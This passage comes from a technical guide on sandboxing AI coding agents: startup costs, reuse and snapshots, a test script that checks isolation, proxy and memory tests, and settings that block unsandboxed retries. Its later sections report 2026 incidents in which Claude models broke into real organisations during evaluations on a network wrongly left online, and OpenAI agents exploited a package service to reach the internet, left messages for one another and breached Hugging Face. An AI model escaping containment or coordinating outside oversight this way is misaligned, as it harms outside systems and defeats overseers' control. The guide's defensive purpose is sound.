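An agent that runs 400 commands in one session, querying the model once before each, would spend 20 minutes waiting for the model and 33 minutes running commands. This assumes 3 seconds per reply, the top of Maiti's range, and 5 seconds per command, since Zheng and colleagues found averages of 4 to 6. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat shorter reply times for Gemini 3 Flash, a fast model. Each round took about 3 seconds, but tools accounted for more than a third of that time.

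| Sandbox | One start | 400 starts | 400 starts, relative to the wait for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | 0.005 s (Sandlock's extra time) | 2 s | 0.2% |
| Container, image on the machine | 0.3 s (assumed) | 2 min | 10% |
| gVisor, from a 32 MB snapshot | 0.42 s (from the formula) | 2 min 48 s | 14% |
| Hosted microVM | 0.61 s (The Code's test) | 4 min 4 s | 20% |
| Container, image downloaded every time | 17.4 s (measured) | 1 h 56 min | 580% |

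If one sandbox is used for the whole session, the startup time in the second column is spent only once. Keeping a process sandbox open saves a trivial amount of time, so there is no reason to do it. Keeping gVisor open saves nearly three minutes out of about 56, which is helpful but not decisive. Starting a new sandbox for each command is unreasonable only in the last row's case, where every command runs on a machine without the image.

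Sandbox startup time matters more with a faster model. If each reply took half a second, the agent would wait only 3 minutes 20 seconds in total for replies, and 400 gVisor starts would nearly double that.

Slower commands can matter as much as slow starts. If gVisor lengthened every command by an assumed 10%, the session would take 3 minutes 20 seconds longer, whether or not the sandbox stayed open. If one puzzling failure took the developer ten minutes to trace, that would add more time than everything else in the example except repeated downloads.

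### Fresh, reused and pre-started sandboxes

A sandbox that stays open keeps whatever earlier commands left there. If a malicious package replaces the `git` program in its container, every later command that calls `git` there runs the replacement. Stray processes and memory accumulate too. Zheng and colleagues found that in most tasks the same test command ran at least three times in a row, and that up to 502 MB stayed in use afterwards.

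Using a new sandbox for each command removes these leftovers, but not anything planted in the workspace, which every sandbox mounts. This limits the benefit for one developer's project. A reasonable compromise is to keep one sandbox per session and replace it after installing a package or running unfamiliar code.

Pools of pre-started sandboxes, such as those in Agent Sandbox, avoid most of the wait for a new sandbox. Google Cloud advertises delays of under a second for its pools, up to 90% less than a normal start. A sandbox from a pool isolates code as well as a new one, provided the operator deletes it after one session instead of returning it to the pool. Idle sandboxes occupy memory, and the operator has to replace them when a security fix comes out.

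Snapshots need more care because every copy starts with the same memory. A password in memory when the snapshot is taken will be in every copy, and the starting values for a program's random numbers may be too. Sivaraman and colleagues also note that some Python packages alter other packages when they load, so a program may behave differently because the snapshot contained a library the program never imported.

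In return, snapshots save a lot of time on varied work. The Readie system picks the most suitable of 33 snapshots for each program. Preparing a sandbox took 0.77 seconds on average, compared with almost 5 seconds using one large image with everything installed. On programs unlike those the researchers had planned for, it took 1.86 seconds. In about 31% of the agent sessions they studied, the agent needed new packages after its first step, so a snapshot prepared in advance can't always include everything. The `invoices` job always needs the same two packages, so an ordinary image is enough.

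Copying a sandbox while it runs would be faster still. Linux can copy an ordinary process almost instantly by letting both copies share memory until one changes it. *Aquifer* (2026) explains that this doesn't carry over to microVMs, because each one needs its own virtual hardware and its own records in the host's kernel. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) reports that existing methods of cloning a microVM write its whole memory to storage and read it back. It instead extends gVisor to share memory between copies. An agent could then try two repairs side by side, but both copies would inherit anything an attacker had already planted.

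### SideKernel and why people skip the sandbox

Speed seems to be a minor reason why people work without a sandbox. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, asked 80 people about their habits before building a sandbox meant to be easy to use. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38%) were using some isolation environment, 7 had stopped, and 35 had never used one. Those 35 could give several reasons:

| Reason for never using a sandbox | People (of 35) |
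|---|---|
| Had never considered it | 21 |
| Didn't know of a good option | 11 |
| Didn't think the security was worth the effort | 9 |
| Thought the agent's built-in sandbox was enough | 7 |
| Had looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 |

Among the 33 current and former users, 8 had trouble with network connections and 8 disliked setting up their tools and logins again. Another 7 found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Only 4 said the sandbox was slow or slowed down their computer.

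This evidence is thin, because Prasakis recruited people through his own contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and a course at Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in security. He calls the survey informal and thinks real adoption is probably well below 38%. That is likely for sandboxes people set up themselves, but the seven who relied on a built-in sandbox may have been using one. Codex turns its sandbox on by default, so some people may be sandboxed without thinking about it. The order of the reasons is more believable than the percentages, though the groups are so small that differences of one or two people aren't meaningful.

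The most common reason fits how the products work. In the survey, 59 of the 68 used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off until the user enables it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that another agent, OpenCode, had permission rules but no sandbox. A user who accepts the defaults may never have to think about isolation, so changing the defaults would probably increase sandbox use more than making sandboxes faster would.

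SideKernel runs Claude Code in a Linux microVM on a Mac. Typing `sclaude` starts a new microVM with the current folder mounted and Claude Code already installed. A small program inside the microVM mounts the files and makes any server the agent starts available on the Mac. The agent can request other files, and the user approves the request outside the sandbox. Copying and pasting text and images works as usual. The login stays on the Mac, where a proxy adds it to Claude's requests.

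Prasakis accepted some risks for convenience. The agent can change or delete anything in the mounted folder, and it can open ports on the host. The user can cut off the internet with one command, but `api.anthropic.com` stays open so that Claude can work. An exception for that same domain let files leave Cowork. Another command, `save`, keeps installed packages and settings for later sandboxes so the user doesn't have to set everything up again, but it also keeps anything malicious the agent has installed.

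Prasakis checked SideKernel and four similar products for 23 features related to the survey's complaints. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and the other three had 12. None of the five could notify a program in the sandbox when a file changed on the host, so a test runner that waits for edits wouldn't detect one made in the developer's usual editor. Prasakis wrote and ran the tests himself, and nobody else tried the products, so the scores don't show which product people find easier to use. SideKernel has had no formal security review.

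Prasakis reports no measurements of SideKernel's start-up time or memory use, and no comparison with running Claude Code directly on the Mac. Figures for other microVMs can't replace these measurements, because SideKernel uses Apple's virtualisation software and a shared folder, while most published tests use Firecracker on Linux servers. SideKernel's design shows how to remove much of the everyday inconvenience of using a microVM, but nobody has yet tested whether more people would then use one.

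## Testing the sandbox and recognising when it has failed

A missing sandbox is easy to overlook because most of an agent's commands do nothing that it would block. The `invoices` tests pass whether or not bubblewrap is running, so the developer can't use them to check isolation. She has to try actions that the policy forbids.

### A test for the sample job

The script below, `probe.py`, tries two things that should work and four that should fail, then repeats all six from a child process. It does no damage even if every limit is missing. Before running it, the developer creates `dummy-key.txt` in her home folder with made-up text in it.

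```python
import socket, subprocess, sys
from pathlib import Path

home, work = Path(sys.argv[1]), Path(sys.argv[2])

def write(folder):
    file = folder / "probe.tmp"
    file.write_text("sandbox test")
    file.unlink()

should_work = {
    "write in the workspace": lambda: write(work / "tests"),
    "import tabulate": lambda: __import__("tabulate"),
}
should_fail = {
    "write in the home folder": lambda: write(home),
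    "write in .git": lambda: write(work / ".git"),
    "read the dummy key": lambda: (home / "dummy-key.txt").read_text(),
    "connect to the internet":
        lambda: socket.create_connection(("1.1.1.1", 443), 5),
}

problems = 0
for checks, expected in [(should_work, "worked"), (should_fail, "blocked")]:
    for name, check in checks.items():
        try:
            check()
            result, detail = "worked", ""
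        except Exception as error:
            result, detail = "blocked", error
        problems += result != expected
        print("ok     " if result == expected else "PROBLEM",
              name, "-", result, detail, flush=True)

if "child" not in sys.argv:
    print("From a child process:", flush=True)
    child = subprocess.run([sys.executable, *sys.argv, "child"])
    problems += child.returncode != 0
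sys.exit(problems > 0)
```

The script connects to a numerical address (a public server) because a failed name lookup could otherwise hide an open connection. The agent can edit anything in `tests`, so the developer should keep the original elsewhere and copy it in before each run. She then starts it in the same way as the tests:

| Sandbox | How to run the script |
|---|---|
| Bubblewrap script | Replace `"$S/venv/bin/pytest"` with `"$S/venv/bin/python" "$P/tests/probe.py" "$HOME" "$P"`, and add `--remount-ro /` after the option that covers `.env` |
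| Docker script | Replace `pytest` with `python tests/probe.py "$HOME" /work` |
| MXC program | After `python.exe`, put the script's path, `C:\Users\dev` and `C:\Users\dev\work\invoices` |
| Coding agent | Ask the agent to run the script with the same two paths, and read the command's own output instead of the agent's summary |

Bubblewrap needs the extra option because its root file system is writable and held in memory. Without the option, a write to the home folder appears to succeed, but the file never reaches the disk.

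The first run should be outside any sandbox, with the same Python environment. All six actions should work there, so the script should report four problems each time it goes through the list. If the connection fails, the laptop may be offline, in which case a "blocked" result inside the sandbox would not show that the sandbox had blocked the connection.

Inside the sandbox, the results should be:

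| Check | Linux, bubblewrap script | Windows, MXC policy |
|---|---|---|
| Write in the workspace | Works | Works |
| Import `tabulate` | Works | Works |
| Write in the home folder | "Read-only file system" | "Permission denied" |
| Write in `.git` | "Read-only file system" | "Permission denied" |
| Read the dummy key | "No such file or directory" | "Permission denied" |
| Connect to the internet | "Network is unreachable" | A permission error or a timeout |
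| Exceed the memory limit (below) | The kernel kills some of the processes | Works, unless the harness adds a job object with a limit |

Other products give different results by default. Under Claude Code's sandbox and Codex's elevated mode on Windows, the dummy key will be readable until the developer blocks it. OpenAI says a Codex permission profile can block it by setting its path to `"none"`. In Copilot and Claude Code, the write in `.git` will succeed.

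### Memory and the egress proxy

A test that tries to use more than 4 GB could freeze the laptop if the limit is missing. It is safer to lower the limit to 512 MB for one run and start three processes that need 400 MB each:

```python
import subprocess, sys

code = ('import time; x = b"x" * (400 * 2**20); '
        'time.sleep(5); print("survived")')
children = [subprocess.Popen([sys.executable, "-c", code])
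            for _ in range(3)]
for child in children:
    child.wait()
```

Any one of the three processes fits within the memory limit, but two together don't, so "survived" should appear at most once. If it appears three times, either there is no limit or the limit applies to each process separately. In the Docker script, both memory options change to `512m`. For bubblewrap, `systemd-run --user --scope -p MemoryMax=512M -p MemorySwapMax=0` goes before `timeout`. Under gVisor, the whole sandbox may stop instead of just one process.

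Installing packages needs a separate test, because the egress proxy is then open. These three commands run inside the sandbox:

```bash
curl -sSI https://pypi.org                 # should work
curl -sSI https://example.com              # the proxy should refuse
curl -sSI --noproxy "*" https://pypi.org   # should find no route
```

The third command ignores the proxy to test whether a program can bypass it. The error messages help tell the cases apart. According to Anthropic, a refusal by the proxy in Claude Code produces a prompt or a 403 response, while a program that tries to connect directly gets a network or name-lookup error. If a prompt appears for `example.com`, the developer should refuse it.

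She should repeat all these tests after changing the policy or updating the operating system, the agent or the container engine, because an update can break a sandbox or fix it. In late 2025, Anthropic's sandbox runtime had a bug that left the network open when the list of allowed domains was empty, the setting a cautious user would choose. `probe.py` returns an error code if any result is wrong, so a launcher can run it first and start the agent only if every test passes.

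If these tests pass, the policy is in force on that computer, but an attack on the kernel could still break the boundary.

### When the sandbox is missing without warning

To stop Claude Code from carrying on without a sandbox, or retrying blocked commands outside it, the developer can put these lines in `~/.claude/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
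    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run on Windows outside WSL2, so the second setting stops Claude Code from starting there. The third setting was less dependable before version 2.1.285, because a project's own settings could turn the retries back on.

A command that a user types at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so to test the sandbox she has to ask Claude to run `probe.py`. If Claude then offers to retry the failed parts without the sandbox, she should decline.

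In Copilot's command-line version, `/sandbox status` shows whether the current session is using the sandbox, and `/sandbox policy` lists the paths and network rules in effect. GitHub warns that the policy summary in the Copilot app shows only the chosen settings and doesn't confirm that the sandbox is running. If Windows can't enforce a policy, Copilot's command rightly fails with an explanation.

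Codex users on Windows can check the elevated sandbox by running `whoami`, which should print the name of a sandbox account. A user in the discussion *Help test experimental Windows sandbox* found that the optional `unified_exec` feature had made commands run outside that account, although the settings still specified the elevated sandbox. After the user turned the feature off and restarted Codex, `whoami` showed the sandbox account and writes outside the workspace failed. Two commands were enough to find the fault, though this was one user on one version. `whoami` can't confirm that MXC's process containers are working, because they run under the developer's own account.

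A sandboxing tool can report protection that isn't available, as MXC's preview did. *Microsoft Execution Containers Provider*, the documentation for Crabbox, a tool that can run commands through MXC, describes standard Windows 11 images on Microsoft's Azure cloud where MXC reported its strongest tier as present, but sandboxes failed to start because the underlying Windows features were turned off. Crabbox's `doctor` command therefore checks by starting a harmless sandbox instead of relying on MXC's report. A failed launch is safe unless the harness then runs the command anyway or switches to weaker protection without telling the user.

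The tier could also change what a policy did. *MXC(Microsoft Execution Containers)* (demondelap1ace, 2026) found that in the June preview, a policy with a denied path produced an error in the strongest tier but worked in the weakest, and the policy file didn't show which tier was active. By October, Microsoft documented denied paths as working in both. Copilot's settings also offered rules for individual hosts as though they worked, despite MXC's gap on macOS. According to the bug report *Docs present local sandbox capabilities (per-host filtering, cross-platform isolation) as working*, the rules also failed on Linux, where Copilot ignored a rule allowing a host when outbound access was off. GitHub has since rewritten the rules.

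### Settings that ran before the user agreed

Some failures happen before the agent runs any commands. Claude Code had flaws that let a downloaded project's hook run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. No sandbox setting would have stopped the hook, because hooks run outside the sandbox.

Anthropic advises developers of similar tools to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and accepting connections from the same machine with the same suspicion as requests from the internet. Users can check whether an agent runs a project's hooks before they trust the project by opening a throwaway project with a hook that only creates an empty file. If the file exists before they answer the trust prompt, the agent isn't safe to open on strangers' repositories.

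The prompt still leaves the decision to the user, and if she approves, the hooks run with all her permissions. Before opening an unfamiliar repository with an agent, she should check `.claude`, `.mcp.json`, `.github/hooks` and `.vscode` in a plain text viewer.

### Commands that leave the sandbox

A permission rule in Claude Code can let commands run outside the sandbox without a prompt. If a user has allowed every command that begins with `curl`, the rule also approves retrying `curl` without the sandbox. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents these retries. Users who need them can instead add a rule that asks about `Bash(dangerouslyDisableSandbox:true)`, which takes precedence over the rule that allows `curl`.

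Commands on the `excludedCommands` list still run outside the sandbox even with retries off, so the list should be empty for `invoices`. When Claude Code asks about such a command, the user can recognise it by the prompt's title, "Bash command (unsandboxed)".

Copilot marks the results of its retries. On Windows, "sandbox relaxed" means it lifted the file and process limits but kept the network restrictions, and "sandbox bypassed" means it lifted all the restrictions. A company can forbid both by setting `sandbox.allowBypass` to `false` in its managed settings.

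### Files and permissions left behind

A sandbox that ends abruptly can leave things on the host that cause confusing faults later:

| What remains | Likely symptom | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's empty read-only files | The "don't ask again" choice doesn't save | `claude doctor` lists them |
| Folders that Copilot created at blocked paths | A folder called `.env` where a program expects a file | List the project's hidden folders, because `git status` doesn't show empty ones |
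| Permission entries from Codex or MXC | SSH rejects a key, or an old sandbox name still has access | `icacls` on the workspace and on private keys |
| Containers or child processes | Memory or processor use that doesn't fall | `docker ps -a`, Task Manager or `ps` |

Only the old permissions are a direct security risk, but the others may tempt a user to turn the sandbox off. Users can delete Claude Code's leftover files once no session is running in that project. demondelap1ace found that the MXC preview ignored errors when it restored permissions, so clean-up in the weakest tier wasn't certain even after a normal run.

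### Anthropic: a test network that wasn't offline

In 2026, two AI companies disclosed that their models had reached outside systems from supposedly isolated tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which Claude had to find hidden text on fictional computers. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment.

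During test runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations, mostly treating those systems as part of the exercise. The models didn't have to defeat the sandbox, because the route to those systems was open. The earliest break-in dated from April, but Anthropic found it only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported an incident of its own. The two organisations Anthropic was able to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

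Only six of the runs were involved. Anthropic had usually reviewed just a sample of test transcripts afterwards, and a random 1% sample of runs would have had about a 94% chance of missing all six. Trying to connect to the internet before the first run would probably have revealed the fault in seconds. The same mistake also affected OpenAI. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test by Irregular in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website.

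Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the environment's configuration. The company now wants evaluators to check that the sandbox is closed before every evaluation, keep the key for the model outside it, and monitor runs and stop any in which a violation occurs. A review of Anthropic's other recent tests found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox tooling, but found several configuration mistakes that models had used without harming outside systems. This fits the pattern of the July cases. For most users, a wrong setting is more likely to cause trouble than a model breaking out of a correctly configured sandbox.

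Anthropic also recommends writing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"). If the statement is wrong, a model may explain away evidence that it is dealing with real systems. The instruction applies either way, although only the sandbox can enforce it.

These are Anthropic's findings about its own failure. The company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

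### OpenAI: an indirect route through a package service

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes that had no direct internet access but could reach an internal service that downloaded software packages from the internet. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in the service, used it to get online and left messages there for one another. They eventually broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and into OpenAI's own research systems.

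`probe.py` would have reported "blocked" for the direct connection and missed the problem, and OpenAI had tested its sandbox too. Any service a sandbox can reach becomes part of the boundary, like the approved domain through which files left Cowork. For each permitted service, the developer needs to check where it can connect and whether one sandbox can leave data there for another. A package service for agents should offer only approved packages, accept no uploads from sandboxes and have no open route to the internet. The `invoices` tests avoid this risk because they run without network access.

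An early warning came in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its tests without understanding what the agents had been doing, and by 8 July the agents were online again.

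The models in both companies' tests ran with reduced safeguards on hacking tasks, so the cases are weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would do this. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT instructions and harness could reduce such behaviour more than a hundredfold. The tasks also contributed. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A developer can remove some of the pressure that such tasks create by telling the agent to stop and report when the sandbox blocks something it needs.

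### Upkeep

Patching has to cover the host's kernel, the sandbox program, the container engine, the agent and the images. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has added the kernel flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Users can check this list to decide which updates are urgent.

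Code in a sandbox can alter any log it can write to, so the useful logs are those that the harness and the egress proxy keep outside the sandbox. The harness should record each command, its time and result, and whether it ran in the sandbox. The proxy should record every destination, including those it refused, and the amount of data sent. A virtual machine needs separate logging because the host's security software can't monitor activity inside it. All these logs may contain secrets from command output, so neither the agent's commands nor its file tools should be able to read them.

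Anthropic points out that when planted text leads an agent to send data through an approved service, the log contains only a normal, authorised request. If the dummy key's made-up text is unique, the developer can also search the agent's transcripts for it. A match means that something read a file it had no reason to open.

If an agent has its own short-lived credentials, the developer can revoke them without locking herself out of her other work, which makes it easier to act on suspicion alone. Revocation is worth testing in advance, because some services keep existing sessions open after a token is revoked.

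### After a suspected breach

For its most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A developer with one agent loses very little by pausing at once. The order of the next steps matters:

1. Stop the agent and disconnect the sandbox from the network. Pause a container or virtual machine instead of closing it, because several of the setups for `invoices` delete their files on exit.
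2. From another device, revoke every credential the sandbox could read or use. If the code may have reached the host, include the SSH keys, cloud keys and browser logins stored there.
3. Copy the logs and the workspace to a safe place. Don't open the workspace in an editor or run Git in it, since planted hooks or settings could run outside the sandbox.
4. Work out which systems the code reached, and tell their owners. Anthropic contacted Irregular and the affected organisations four days after it began its review.
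5. Rebuild the sandbox from a clean image and a copy of the project from before the incident. If the code may have gained administrator rights on the host, reinstall the operating system.
6. Find the cause and add a check for it to `probe.py` before restarting. In a team, someone should have clear authority to stop a run, and someone has to approve its return. OpenAI has since written rules for both.
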